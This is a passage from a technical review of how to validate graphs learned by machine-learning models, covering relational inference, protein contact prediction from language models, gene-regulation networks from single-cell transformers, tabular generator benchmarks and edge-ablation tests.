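The form of the messages can matter just as much. In the oscillator system, the influence of one node on another depends on the difference between their phases. When Sun and colleagues let messages depend only on the sender, NOGI's AUPRC fell from 1.00 to 0.04, which is chance level. Manenti and colleagues found that moderate errors in a model's function did little harm to the graph, but Sun and colleagues' result shows that leaving out the essential part of the interaction can ruin it.

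Discrete edges don't seem to explain the difference. NRI succeeded with discrete edge types, but Sun and colleagues found that sampling edges with Gumbel-softmax made NOGI worse in all four settings they tried. On springs, its AUPRC fell from 1.00 to 0.34. NOGI uses the same graph for the whole dataset, so random sampling adds noise to a fixed quantity. Webb and colleagues found that even NRI can sometimes do without sampling.

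The time between observations matters because a change in one particle can spread to others before the next observation. When a model is given only every fiftieth state, the change may have passed through several particles, and a model that predicts each observation in one step may add false edges to account for these indirect effects. On springs recorded at that rate, NOGI had an AUPRC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for a single-step version. When every state was available, both scored 1.00.

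Some failures occur because it is difficult to learn the graph and the interactions together. On one type of ten-node neuron network, NOGI's average AUPRC was only 0.71. When Sun and colleagues froze the interaction function NOGI had learned on another network and trained only the new graph, the AUPRC rose to 1.00. The original data had contained enough information, but training had sometimes settled on a poor solution. Someone with several datasets from the same kind of system could use this approach without knowing any of the true graphs.

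For larger systems, background knowledge can reduce the number of possible edges. *Hierarchical Relational Inference* (Stanić, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2021) extended NRI to objects made of parts, and let messages travel only between a part and its parent or between parts of the same parent. An object with four parts, each with four smaller parts, has 21 nodes and 210 pairs, but only 50 of those pairs can exchange messages. Stanić and colleagues report that their model discovered the hidden graph in simulations of springs arranged in such a hierarchy. The restriction helps only if the real system has the same structure, because the model can't represent a direct link between parts that belong to different parents.

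## Testing edges on real data from proteins and genes

For real data, the best substitute for a known graph is a measurement that doesn't involve the model. Crystallography shows which parts of a protein touch, and experiments that turn down one gene show which other genes respond. Published lists of known relations are another source, but they cover only pairs that someone has studied.

### What an incomplete list does to false positives

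Researchers often score gene networks against two lists, TRRUST and Omnipath. TRRUST collects published links between transcription factors (the proteins that turn genes on or off) and their target genes. Omnipath combines many sources into about 90,000 links. If a pair is missing from either list, the two may be unrelated, or nobody may have looked for a link between them.

In the earlier example, a table has 100 features and 200 true edges, and a model finds 180 of the true edges and adds 238 false ones. Suppose the reference list contains only 50 of the true edges, chosen at random.

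| Measure | Scored against all 200 true edges | Scored against the list of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges counted as correct | 180 | 45 |
| Edges counted as false | 238 | 373 |
| Precision | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.912 |

The learned graph is the same in both columns, but the second counts 135 real edges as errors because the list omits them. Measured precision is proportional to the share of true edges on the list, so low precision against a short list is poor evidence that the edges are false. AUROC hardly changes because only 150 of the 4,900 unlisted pairs are true edges.

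The gaps in real lists are harder to deal with because biologists study some genes far more than others, so a method can raise its AUROC just by giving well-studied genes high scores. A list can also include links that don't exist in the tissue under study. In *scPRINT*, Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) expected very low AUPRCs against Omnipath because many of its links hold only in some cells and it contains a small fraction of all real links.

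The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether more data improves a graph. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, scored attention between 1,930 genes. TRRUST lists only 51 of the roughly 3.7 million directed pairs these genes form. Keeping the 100 strongest targets of each gene gives 193,000 edges, so the F1 score couldn't exceed about 0.0005 even if the graph contained all 51 listed pairs. When the number of cells rose from 200 to 1,000, F1 fell in all nine runs, while average AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

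### Proteins, where the reference is nearly complete

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard types. The chain folds up, so positions far apart along it can end up touching. When two positions touch, a mutation at one often needs a compensating change at the other, so over millions of years the two vary together across related proteins. In the terms used so far, a feature is the amino acid at one position, a row is one protein from the family, and the solved structure provides the true graph. Two positions are in contact if they lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other.

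Biologists could recover contacts from protein sequences before language models existed. They align thousands of related proteins and estimate which positions depend on each other directly, for example by inverting a covariance matrix or fitting a Potts model, a similar approach for categorical data such as amino acids. These methods serve as a positive control.

A protein language model such as ESM-2 learns to fill in hidden amino acids in single sequences. Every position is sometimes the target, whereas the table models that Dubbeldam and colleagues tested predicted only one column. The usual metric is the share of the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs that are contacts, chosen from pairs at least 24 positions apart in a protein with $L$ positions.

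Vig and colleagues reported in 2020 that attention in protein models reflects contacts. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) describes how Rao and colleagues then fitted a regression to known contacts, using the attention heads of an earlier model as inputs. The regression gave weight to about 102 of 660 heads and reached a precision of 0.533. A plain average of its ten best heads did better. Because the regression was fitted to solved structures, this result shows that attention contains information about contacts, but not that an unselected attention map is a contact map.

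Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, wanted a readout that used no known contacts. Their categorical Jacobian measures how the model's output at one position responds to a change at another:

$$J[i,a,j,b] = \text{logit}_j(b \mid x_i \to a) - \text{logit}_j(b \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the original sequence, $x_i \to a$ means that amino acid $a$ replaces the one at position $i$, and the logit is the model's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$. The strength $S_{ij}$ of each pair is the square root of the sum of the squared centred entries over all $a$ and $b$. The calculation needs about 19 model runs per position, or 5,700 for a protein of 300 amino acids.

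The last step is a correction that would be useful well beyond proteins. Some positions have high scores with every other position, so the average product correction subtracts what the row and column averages predict:

$$S_{ij}^{\text{corr}} = S_{ij} - \frac{\bar S_{i\cdot}\,\bar S_{\cdot j}}{\bar S}.$$

If a score is only the product of two single-position strengths, $S_{ij} = u_iu_j$, the subtracted term is also $u_iu_j$ (ignoring the diagonal), so the corrected score is zero. The correction therefore removes edges that exist only because both ends are hubs.

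According to Thorstenson, the original test, which used 1,431 protein chains, a looser definition of contact and $L$ pairs per protein, gave a precision of 0.80, compared with 0.61 for an inverse-covariance method. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports replicating the findings on 50 proteins from the same set.

### How much help the readout had

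Thorstenson compared the categorical Jacobian with a simpler readout. The simpler readout ranks the attention heads by how well they find contacts in ten proteins with known structures, then averages the ten best heads for every other protein. The table gives the precision for an ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters.

| Readout | Known structures used | Runs per protein | Older benchmark | Recent proteins |
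|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical Jacobian | none | about 19 per position | 0.733 | 0.369 |
| Best single head | unclear | 1 | 0.678 | 0.396 |
| Average of ten heads | ten, to choose the heads | 1 | 0.78 | 0.459 |

The 0.78 comes from a sample of 40 proteins, and the other two older scores come from a sample of 200. The paper describes the single head both as one head for all proteins and as the best head for each protein, so it is unclear what supervision was used to choose it. Choosing the best head for each protein would require the test protein's own structure, so the score would overstate how well the head works on proteins whose structures are unknown.

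Choosing the heads takes only ten labelled proteins, and the chosen heads also find contacts in other proteins. This transfer depends on a contact being the same kind of relation in every protein, so that a head that finds contacts in one protein is likely to find them in another.

The recent proteins are a test of whether the model depends on similar sequences in its training data. Thorstenson started with 553 structures published after ESM-2's training data cutoff, removed those with a close match in a large sequence database, and kept 39 that were long enough, ten for choosing heads and 29 for testing. Precision fell by 30 to 36 percentage points. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper limit on the effect of overlap with the training data, because the recent proteins may also be harder.

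There are two more reasons to be cautious about this comparison. The recent set uses different atoms than the older benchmark to measure distances, so the reference changed along with the proteins. Also, ESM-2 was not trained on structures, so it can't have memorised the contacts. Like the classical methods, a model that learns which positions vary together needs related sequences, and the filter removed the proteins with close relatives, so some loss of precision would be expected even from a model that had learned exactly what biologists hoped.

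Results on other models suggest that this success has limits. In two models that predict each amino acid only from those before it, the signal nearly disappeared, and the larger model's best head had a precision of 0.193. Thorstenson notes that these models differ from the others in several ways, so the direction of prediction may not be the cause. For RNA, *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (2026) finds that the categorical Jacobian is noisy and that memorisation affects common structure benchmarks. A readout that works for proteins therefore needs new validation on other molecules, even closely related ones.

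### Correct contacts and an unsettled explanation

Many researchers take the accurate contacts as proof that protein language models compute the same statistics as the classical methods. Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested this in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* by renaming the amino acids in the same way at every position of every sequence in a family. For example, every leucine might become lysine, every lysine tryptophan, and so on through the alphabet. This does not change how strongly any two positions vary together, and they prove that a classical method fitted to the renamed sequences returns the same contacts.

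A further test measured how many of a model's own top contacts remained after amino acids were renamed. Random renaming mixes unlike amino acids, while the milder version swaps only chemically similar ones.

| Model | Random renaming | Renaming within similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer, which reads an alignment | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.056 | 0.414 |
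| Inverse covariance | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A renamed sequence differs from the original at most positions, which alone might confuse a model. To check this, Batra and Keluskar took a protein in which the milder renaming changed 76 of 104 positions and put random amino acids at the same 76 positions. The milder renaming preserved 70 per cent of the contacts and the random substitutions about 1 per cent, so the number of changes couldn't explain the loss. The share preserved varies between proteins, though, and in one small protein even the milder renaming preserved only 7 per cent.

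The test shows that these models need more than the co-variation of positions to find contacts, though they may still use co-variation. ESM-2 reads one sequence at a time, so any information it has about a protein family must be stored in its weights, under the ordinary letters. Renaming the letters may prevent the model from identifying the family and using that information. The classical methods avoid this problem because researchers refit them to the renamed sequences. A language model trained from scratch on consistently renamed proteins would probably pass the test too, since the letters are arbitrary symbols to an untrained network. Batra and Keluskar acknowledge that they didn't test retrained models.

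They also say the drop on recent proteins shows that the letters carry predictive information independent of co-variation. The drop alone doesn't establish this, since harder proteins or missing relatives could also cause it.

The data claim still holds for natural proteins, because the structures confirm the edges however the model found them. But how the model found them matters to someone who wants contacts for an artificial protein. On ubiquitin, a natural protein, ESM-2's precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053 after random renaming, while the classical method's stayed at 0.316. Edges that are reliable on natural sequences may therefore be unreliable on sequences unlike any in nature.

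### Genes, where the edges failed harder tests

Single-cell sequencing counts how many RNA copies of each gene a cell contains. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on such counts from millions of cells, and biologists have used the attention between genes as a map of which genes regulate which. In a preprint, Kendiukhov tested this map against an experiment that reduced the activity of one gene at a time in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells.

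For each of 280 genes that were turned down, the study ranked the other 1,999 genes by the strength of their attention edge with it. AUROC measured how well this ranking separated genes whose expression changed from those whose expression didn't. A gene can respond indirectly, through several others, so this tests a claim about total causal effects, not whether an edge is direct.

Geneformer's attention had an average AUROC of 0.704, and plain correlation computed from the same cells had 0.703. Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 for the attention using separate brain data, so a search for the best layer can't have inflated attention's score. A secondary search over all 18 layers found one with an AUROC of 0.743.

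The controls show why neither score is evidence for the edges, although both look like modest evidence on their own. The table gives the main results for K562 and for RPE1, a retinal cell line in which attention clearly beat correlation. The attention comes from layer 13 for K562 and, in the comparison of edges, layer 15 for RPE1.

| Result | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation edges, AUROC | 0.703 | 0.658 |
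| Attention edges, AUROC | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Variance of the other gene alone, AUROC | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three single-gene features together, AUROC | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Attention on matched genes, AUROC | 0.609 | 0.568 |
| Above-chance attention signal lost after residualisation | 76% | 88% |

### Single-feature baselines

The simplest control replaces the edge score with a property of one gene. Kendiukhov used the gene's variance across cells, its average expression, and its dropout rate (the share of cells in which sequencing detected no copies). In K562, these properties had AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.88, higher than those of either kind of edge.

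Ranking genes by their variance gives the same order whichever gene the experimenters turned down, so the ranking can't contain information about a particular pair. Yet it predicts the responses better than attention does. Some genes probably respond to many interventions, and changes in strongly expressed genes are easier to detect. An edge score that is high for such genes will get an AUROC well above 0.5 even if it identifies no relations between genes.

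One can copy this control by extending the earlier check, which scored each pair by the product of its two variances, to every simple property of either feature or of both. In a medical table, these properties could be a column's variance or its share of missing values. If any of them does as well as the learned graph, the graph's score is not yet evidence about how the two features in a pair are related.

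### Incremental value

A graph can do worse than a baseline and still add something to it. To test for this, fit a model that predicts the outcome from single-feature properties, then fit another that also receives the edge score, and compare them on data that neither has seen:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{gene } j \text{ responds to } i) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{mean}_j + \beta_2\,\text{variance}_j + \beta_3\,\text{dropout}_j + \beta_4\,\text{edge}_{ij}.$$

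Kendiukhov did this on 559,720 pairs, 2.8 per cent of which were responses. Adding attention lowered the AUROC by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002.

How the data are split matters because the main analysis held out whole interventions, so the same responding gene could appear in both training and test data. Further analyses also held out the responding genes, and used decision trees in case the relation wasn't linear. The largest gain in any analysis was 0.009 in AUPRC, less than 4 per cent of the baseline's value. Checking AUPRC makes the negative result more convincing because responses are rare.

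### Residualisation

Residualisation removes from the edge scores whatever single-feature properties can predict. One fits a regression of the edge score on those properties in four fifths of the data, predicts the scores in the remaining fifth, and subtracts the prediction. Repeating this for each fifth leaves a residual for every pair. The share of the signal that survives is

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{residual}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}.$$

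Against TRRUST, attention's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.54, leaving about a quarter of its above-chance signal. Correlation's AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.62, leaving about 91 per cent.

This control can remove too much. If transcription factors have distinctive expression levels, a regression on expression will remove part of the true signal along with the confounding. A large drop in the score therefore shows that simple properties could account for it, but doesn't prove that they do.

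### Matching

Matching tests the same thing without relying on a regression of the edge scores. Each gene that responded to an intervention is matched with several that didn't but have similar average expression, variance and dropout, to see whether the edge scores still separate the responders from their matches. Kendiukhov used five matches per responder, chosen by their predicted probability of responding given these three properties.

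In K562, attention still had an AUROC of 0.609 on the matched genes, well above chance, but adding it to the single-gene features gained nothing even on these genes. These results are hard to reconcile, because if the matching had worked perfectly, the single-gene features would have been nearly useless and attention should have added something. The matching may have left some differences between the groups. Or attention may rank genes usefully within one intervention but on a scale that varies between interventions, so that a single regression over all interventions can't use the ranking. Scoring the three single-gene features on the matched genes, and rescaling attention within each intervention, would help separate the two explanations.

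### Random graphs that keep every gene's number of edges

Shuffling the names in a learned graph, as described earlier, moves its hubs to other features. A stricter control keeps the hubs in place by repeatedly swapping the ends of two edges in the reference list, so that A–x and B–y become A–y and B–x. Each gene keeps the same number of edges but has different partners. If the learned graph matches the rewired lists nearly as well as the real one, it captures which genes have many links but little about which genes they link to.

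Attention in K562 had an AUROC of about 0.63 on the rewired lists and 0.66 on the real one, so most of its above-chance score came from the number of links per gene. The remaining 0.03 was only just significant (p = 0.023). Kendiukhov's main text also gives values of 0.69 and 0.76 next to the attention results, but the supplement shows that these are for correlation edges in other data.

### The cells where attention won

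In RPE1, attention scored 0.09 higher than correlation over more than 1,100 interventions, too large a difference to be chance. Kendiukhov still doesn't count it as evidence of regulation, because every control led to the same conclusion as in K562. The most direct support comes from the matched comparison, in which responders and non-responders had similar expression. Attention scored 0.568 and correlation 0.561, so almost all of the advantage disappeared. Attention seems to have reflected single-gene properties more closely than correlation did in these cells.

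Which kind of edge scores higher also depends on the experiment. In another experiment, which increased gene activity in K562 cells instead of reducing it, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. Whichever scores higher, the result means little until both are compared with the single-feature baselines.

### Two statements about the surviving signal

The preprint states that attention loses about 76 per cent of its signal against TRRUST when expression is taken into account, but also that 97 per cent survives. The supplement shows that the two calculations remove different things.

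| | 76% lost | 97% retained |
|---|---|---|
| What the analysis removes | expression covariates | the correlation between the two genes' expression |
| Measure | AUROC, 0.66 to 0.54 | partial correlation with being on the list, 0.363 to 0.353 |
| Pairs | all candidate pairs | listed pairs and matched unlisted pairs |

Both can be true if attention picks out genes that are strongly expressed or highly variable, whether or not their expression rises and falls together. Kendiukhov gives essentially this explanation, that the main confounder is the properties of single genes rather than the co-expression of pairs. The preprint doesn't list the covariates behind the 76 per cent, so some uncertainty remains.

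This reconciliation fits poorly with the title's claim that attention captures co-expression. If 97 per cent of the match with TRRUST remains after controlling for co-expression, co-expression doesn't produce the match. The supplement's restatement is more accurate: attention reflects real biological structure, including regulation, but in a form that adds nothing to single-gene features when predicting responses.

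The preprint also has conflicting figures for attention's advantage over correlation in K562, and this discrepancy is harder to resolve. The advantage is 0.001 in the text but 0.060 in a bootstrap analysis of the same number of interventions, with an interval from 0.040 to 0.080. In a supplementary table, the best layer scores 0.787 and correlation 0.706. The choice of layer may explain the differences, but the preprint doesn't include that explanation. It would be unwise to rely on the claim that attention and correlation are exactly level. The conclusion about baselines is safer, since variance scored 0.887 in the same table, higher than both.

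### What the negative result can't settle

Kendiukhov concedes that the study has no decisive positive control, so its tests might reject a good graph as well as a bad one. In a smaller comparison on 500 brain cells, attention had an AUROC of 0.524, while GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, two methods designed to infer gene networks, had 0.523 and 0.526. Because these methods also scored close to chance (0.5), the problem may lie in the reference list or the data.

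The preprint answers that the tests do detect differences, such as the reversal between experiments, and that the interval around the incremental value is very narrow. This evidence rules out noise as the reason for the null result, but it doesn't show how strong a pairwise signal must be for the test to detect it. Anyone reusing the procedure could measure this by artificially raising the edge scores of some real responders and finding the smallest increase that the test detects.

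The TRRUST tests have a further weakness. In one set of immune cells, 13 of the 18 transcription factors had only one listed target among the genes analysed, so each factor's AUROC depended on the rank of a single gene.

Two attempts to get a better graph from the same kind of model had limited success. One computes edges separately within groups of similar cells, to limit the dilution from averaging. It worked well in simulations, where the F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.90 in one setting. With Geneformer's real attention, the largest gain in AUROC was 0.060, and the best layer didn't improve. The other compares what genes receive through attention, which depends on the values as well as the weights. It did worse than the weights alone, with an AUROC of 0.587 for predicting responses. Kendiukhov also tested the use claim by removing the heads that best matched known regulation, which the next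 section covers with other interventions on models.

### Useful networks from scPRINT

Kalfon and colleagues reached a more favourable view with scPRINT, a transformer trained on more than 50 million cells with gene networks as a main purpose. They extracted one network for each of 26 cell types and compared it with Omnipath. On average, scPRINT recovered 67 per cent more of the listed links than GENIE3, and scGPT recovered 42 per cent more than GENIE3. In scPRINT's networks, about 20 per cent of the transcription factors with suitable data had edges enriched for targets confirmed in experiments, the best result of any method in the comparison.

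Some versions of scPRINT used some of the known links to choose attention heads. For one version, Kalfon and colleagues gave a classifier half of Omnipath and one cell type from each dataset, chose the heads that best predicted those links, and used the same heads for the other cell types. This is legitimate supervision with a held-out test, like the ten labelled proteins. But heads chosen with Omnipath gave little or no benefit on experimental references, which overlap little with Omnipath. On a large experiment in K562 cells, GENIE3 beat scPRINT until the researchers chose the heads using part of that experiment's results.

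Prior knowledge may account for some of the success. scPRINT receives ESM-2's description of each gene's protein and the gene's location in the genome, so an edge between two genes could reflect similar proteins or neighbouring positions even if their expression is unrelated. In a simulation based on a published network, only scPRINT recovered meaningful links. Kalfon and colleagues suggest that it may have learned common links from that network while training on real cells, in which case those edges did not come from the simulated data.

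The scPRINT paper compares its model with four other network methods, but not with single-gene properties. It notes that a method could do well on one experimental reference by predicting only the most highly connected transcription factors. It also reverses the direction of the learned matrix for Omnipath but not for the experimental references, because the lists have their hubs in different places. Both points are good reasons to run the degree-preserving control.

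The two studies are compatible. Kendiukhov didn't test scPRINT, and also found that attention in Geneformer's late layers matched TRRUST well above chance, with an AUROC of 0.75 in the best layer. A biologist could reasonably use scPRINT's edges to decide which genes to examine first. To claim that a particular edge reflects regulation, she would need the controls above or an experiment on that pair of genes.

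### Why proteins and genes gave different results

The comparison is imperfect because a contact is an undirected physical relation, whereas turning down a gene tests a causal effect that may pass through other genes. Even so, several explanations for the difference in results can be tested, and researchers have partly tested some of them.

| Possible explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Protein data contain a recoverable graph and gene data may not | Partly tested: classical methods find contacts, while purpose-built gene methods were near chance on one small dataset |
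| Gene lists are incomplete | Can't explain the null result on responses, which the experiments measured directly |
| Single-gene properties dominate the gene tests | Tested in two cell lines, with the same result in both |
| Protein readouts remove hub effects and gene readouts don't | Conjecture: the studies don't apply the average product correction to gene attention |
| Training rewards co-expression instead of causal structure | Conjecture by Kendiukhov |
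| A contact means the same in every protein, but regulation varies between cells | Partly tested: chosen heads transfer to new proteins, but heads chosen with one gene reference do little for another |

Protein models, like gene models, learn only from what varies together. In proteins, much of that shared variation comes from physical contact, so a model that learns it well also learns something about structure. Two genes, however, can vary together because one regulates the other, because a third regulates both, or because the sample mixes different types of cell. The same kind of training could therefore give a much more useful graph for proteins than for genes, but showing this would require training comparable models on simulated data in which only the source of the shared variation differs.

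The hub explanation would be much easier to test. Applying the average product correction to Geneformer's attention takes a few lines of code and no retraining, and one could then rerun the incremental-value test on the same 280 interventions. A gain would mean that hub effects had hidden information about pairs. If there were still no gain, the correction would be a less likely explanation for the success with proteins.

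## Testing whether the model behaves as its graph says

Turning down a gene in an experiment can show whether other genes respond, but not whether Geneformer uses the edges between them. Showing that a model uses an edge requires testing the model itself. For a generative model, the easiest place to start is the rows it generates, because testing them requires no access to the model's internals.

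### Testing the independences in generated rows

If someone reads a learned graph as a dependency graph, every missing edge is a prediction about the generated rows. The two features should be conditionally independent given the others. Suppose a generator's graph is the chain $x_0 - x_1 - x_2$, with no edge between the ends. In 1,000 generated rows, neighbours correlate at 0.8 and the ends at 0.75. The partial correlation of the ends is then

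$$\rho_{02\cdot 1} = \frac{0.75 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.8^2} = \frac{0.11}{0.36} \approx 0.31.$$

With 1,000 rows, the standard error is about 0.03, so the estimate is about ten standard errors from zero. The generated rows contain a dependency that the graph leaves out.

Running the same test on the real rows helps to locate the error:

| Partial correlation in the real rows | In the generated rows | What the missing edge describes correctly |
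|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | The data, but not the generator's output |
| 0.31 | 0 | The generator's output, but not the data |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | Neither |

In the last row, the generator has learned the dependency and only the graph is wrong. Someone who judged the generator by its graph would wrongly conclude that it hadn't learned the dependency.

A generator can produce as many rows as the user wants, so any departure from independence eventually becomes statistically significant. With 100,000 rows, a partial correlation of 0.01 is about three standard errors from zero. It is better to decide beforehand how large a departure would matter and generate enough rows to measure it. For features that aren't jointly normal, a flexible model can replace the partial correlation. If the model predicts $x_2$ better on new generated rows when given both $x_0$ and $x_1$ than when given $x_1$ alone, then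 $x_0$ and $x_2$ are dependent given $x_1$.

This test applies only to a graph that someone reads as a dependency graph, and not to a decoder's wiring such as SAG-VAE's.

### Benchmarks of generated tables

Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025) ran tests of this kind on nine generators in *How Well Does Your Tabular Generator Learn the Structure of Tabular Data?* They simulated a table from each of seven expert-validated causal graphs, which had between 7 and 223 features, and trained the generators on these tables. They worked out from each graph which features should be conditionally independent, then tested whether the synthetic rows had the same independences and dependences. Their global score covers all the features, while their local score covers only relations that involve the target column.

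*TabStruct*, the 2026 version of the benchmark, covers 13 generators and 29 datasets, six of which have known graphs. Both versions rescale the scores on each dataset between the worst and the best result, so the generator in last place scores 0 even if some of the independences held. The table gives some of the global scores, with the 2026 values multiplied by 100.

| Generator | 2025, classification | 2025, regression | 2026 |
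|---|---|---|---|
| TabSyn (diffusion) | – | – | 70 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 24 | 10 | 69 |
| TVAE (variational autoencoder) | 64 | 53 | 40 |
| Bayesian network | 45 | 78 | 35 |
| SMOTE (interpolation between real rows) | 35 | 69 | 30 |
| GOGGLE (learned feature graph) | 0 | 22 | 14 |
| CTGAN (generator and discriminator) | 51 | 12 | 8 |

TabDDPM was last on regression tables in 2025 and nearly first in 2026. The two versions differ in their datasets, how they calculate the score and how many synthetic rows they test, and any of these could have contributed to the change. A generator's ranking is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another table. GOGGLE did badly in both versions, although it is one of the few models here designed to learn relations between columns.

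The 2026 score also depends on the number of rows, because it counts an independence as preserved if a statistical test doesn't reject it at the 1 per cent level. With only 100 rows, two features that have a partial correlation of 0.2 would usually pass as independent. Including dependences in the score helps, because a generator that produces unrelated columns would fail on those.

A generator's local and global scores can differ greatly, which is the most useful finding for someone choosing a generator. SMOTE had the best local score in 2026 (0.82) but a global score of only 0.30. A predictor trained on SMOTE's synthetic rows did nearly as well as one trained on real rows, because predicting the target depends mostly on relations that involve the target. Across the generators, usefulness for predicting the target had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the local score and 0.14 with the global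 score. A hospital that tests synthetic records only by predicting one diagnosis would learn little about whether the other columns relate to each other correctly.

### A proxy for tables without a known graph

For real tables, *TabStruct* proposes a measure called global utility. For each column in turn, it trains predictors on synthetic rows and on real rows, using all the other columns as inputs, and tests both on held-out real rows. The utility of column $j$ is

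$$U_j = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on synthetic rows}}{\text{accuracy after training on real rows}}$$

for categories. For numbers, it is the error after training on real rows divided by the error after training on synthetic ones. Global utility is the average over all columns. Its rank correlation with the global independence score was 0.84 on the six datasets with known graphs, so it can help in choosing between generators. On the 23 real datasets, the three diffusion models, TabSyn, TabDiff and TabDDPM, did best.

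Global utility can still be high when a generator adds a false dependency. Suppose the real data follow the chain, with its ends correlated at 0.64, but the ends correlate at 0.75 in the generated rows tested above. The best linear predictor of $x_2$ in the generated rows is $0.31x_0 + 0.56x_1$. Its root-mean-square error on real rows is 0.627, compared with 0.600 for the correct predictor, so the utility of $x_2$ is 0.96. The utility is also 0.96 for $x_0$ and is 0.99 for $x_1$, so the global utility is 0.97. A user would probably consider that a good score, although the generated rows clearly violate the graph.

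*TabStruct* presents the correlation with the independence score as an empirical finding and doesn't claim to prove a connection. Its results include exceptions, such as the Bayesian network and a tree-based generator called ARF, which both had an independence score of 0.35 but had utilities of 0.49 and 0.68, respectively.

### Why good output doesn't confirm an internal graph

The diffusion models did best without learning an explicit adjacency matrix. A model can therefore generate the right dependencies through its ordinary weights, and a model that contains a matrix may do the same if its decoder doesn't use the matrix.

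A quick check is to generate rows twice from the same latents, once with the learned matrix and once with a shuffled version. If the rows are the same, the model doesn't use the matrix. If they differ, the matrix as a whole affects the output, but testing a claim about one edge means changing that edge.

### Deleting an edge

A fair test of an edge starts with a written prediction of which outputs will change when the edge is deleted, and roughly by how much, so that the result can contradict it. With one round of message passing, deleting the edge from $i$ to $j$ can change only the output for feature $j$. With two rounds, it can also change the outputs for features that receive messages from $j$.

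Take the model discussed earlier that predicts $x_2$ in the chain as $0.64x_1 + 0.2x_0$, using a feature with no true edge to the target. There are two ways to delete an edge, and they answer different questions:

| Edge deleted | Error if the other weight stays the same | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 0.360 |
| From $x_0$ | 0.386 | 0.360 |
| From $x_1$ | 0.784 | 0.590 |

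Deleting the edge from $x_0$ without retraining makes the predictions slightly worse, because this model uses $x_0$. After retraining without the edge, the model predicts better than it originally did with it. Deletion alone tests whether the existing model uses the edge, while retraining tests whether a model of this kind needs the edge to predict well.

For a claim that the model uses an edge, the change in the output is more informative than the change in the error. Here the prediction changes by $0.2x_0$, which is easy to detect row by row, while the squared error rises by only 3 per cent. Deleting a harmful edge could even lower the error, although the model was using it.

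Deleting almost any strong connection will change something, so the effect of deleting the edge should be compared with the effects of deleting randomly chosen edges of similar strength in the same layer. If deleting it has a larger effect than deleting any of 99 such edges, the p-value is 0.01. It is just as useful to do the opposite and delete every edge that the published graph leaves out. If the output changes a lot, the model uses connections that are missing from the graph.

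### Trying the test on a network with known computation

An ablation test can produce false edges and miss real ones. Researchers can measure how often this happens by running the test on a network whose computation is known by construction. The following small network shows two common errors.

The network computes one output from $x_0$ and $x_1$. A connection from $x_0$ has a strength of 0.9, but its message is always 1, and the output layer subtracts that 1. The value of $x_1$, which is zero on average, arrives by two routes, A and B, each with a strength of 0.5. The network takes whichever of the two values is larger in absolute value and multiplies it by 0.8. The output is therefore always $0.8x_1$, regardless of $x_0$.

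| What is removed | Does it carry information that affects the output? | Effect of setting the message to zero | Effect of setting it to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection from $x_0$ | no | Output falls by 1 in every row | None |
| Route A alone | yes | None | None |
| Route B alone | yes | None | None |
| Routes A and B together | yes | Output no longer depends on $x_1$ | Output no longer depends on $x_1$ |

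Reading the strengths as a graph gives a strong false edge from $x_0$. Setting messages to zero appears to confirm this edge, because the rest of the network normally receives a message of 1, and a zero puts it in a state that never normally occurs. Replacing the message with its average, or with the message from a randomly chosen row, avoids this error. There are two routes from $x_1$, and setting only one to zero or to its average has no effect because the other still delivers the value. Removing both together reveals them. Putting a message from a randomly chosen row into a single route also works, because the network uses the replacement whenever it is larger in magnitude than the real value.

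Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, can build larger networks of this kind by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of transformers, each trained to follow a known circuit. Both work with sequences of tokens, so someone testing a model for tables would have to build a similar network with columns as inputs.

The key measure of a test is the share of its reported edges that are false. Suppose a network has 100 connections and uses ten of them. If a test detects nine of those ten but also reports 10% of the 90 unused connections, half of the 18 edges it reports are false. Such a test can't on its own support a claim about a single edge in a real model. Compiled networks tend to be tidier than trained ones, so the share of false edges could well be higher in a real model.

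### Redundancy and unreadable states in table models

Both problems in the small network also occur in large models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports redundancy in TabICLv2, a model that compresses each row of a table into one list of numbers and then compares the rows in twelve blocks of attention. Removing any one block lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, but making the attention uniform in all twelve lowered it by 29 points. Someone who tested the blocks only one at a time might have concluded that attention between rows hardly mattered.

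Their experiments also show that an ablation can greatly reduce a model's accuracy while leaving most of the information in place. Biloš and colleagues zeroed the last stage of the part of TabICLv2 that combines the columns into the compressed rows, and final accuracy fell by 28 points. They then tested whether the internal states still contained the labels by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on those states. A probe trained on the intact model fell from an accuracy of 0.812 to 0.555 when tested on the damaged states, but a new probe trained on the damaged states reached 0.752. The ablation had changed the form of the remaining information so that the old probe couldn't decode it, and the later layers of the model probably couldn't use it either.

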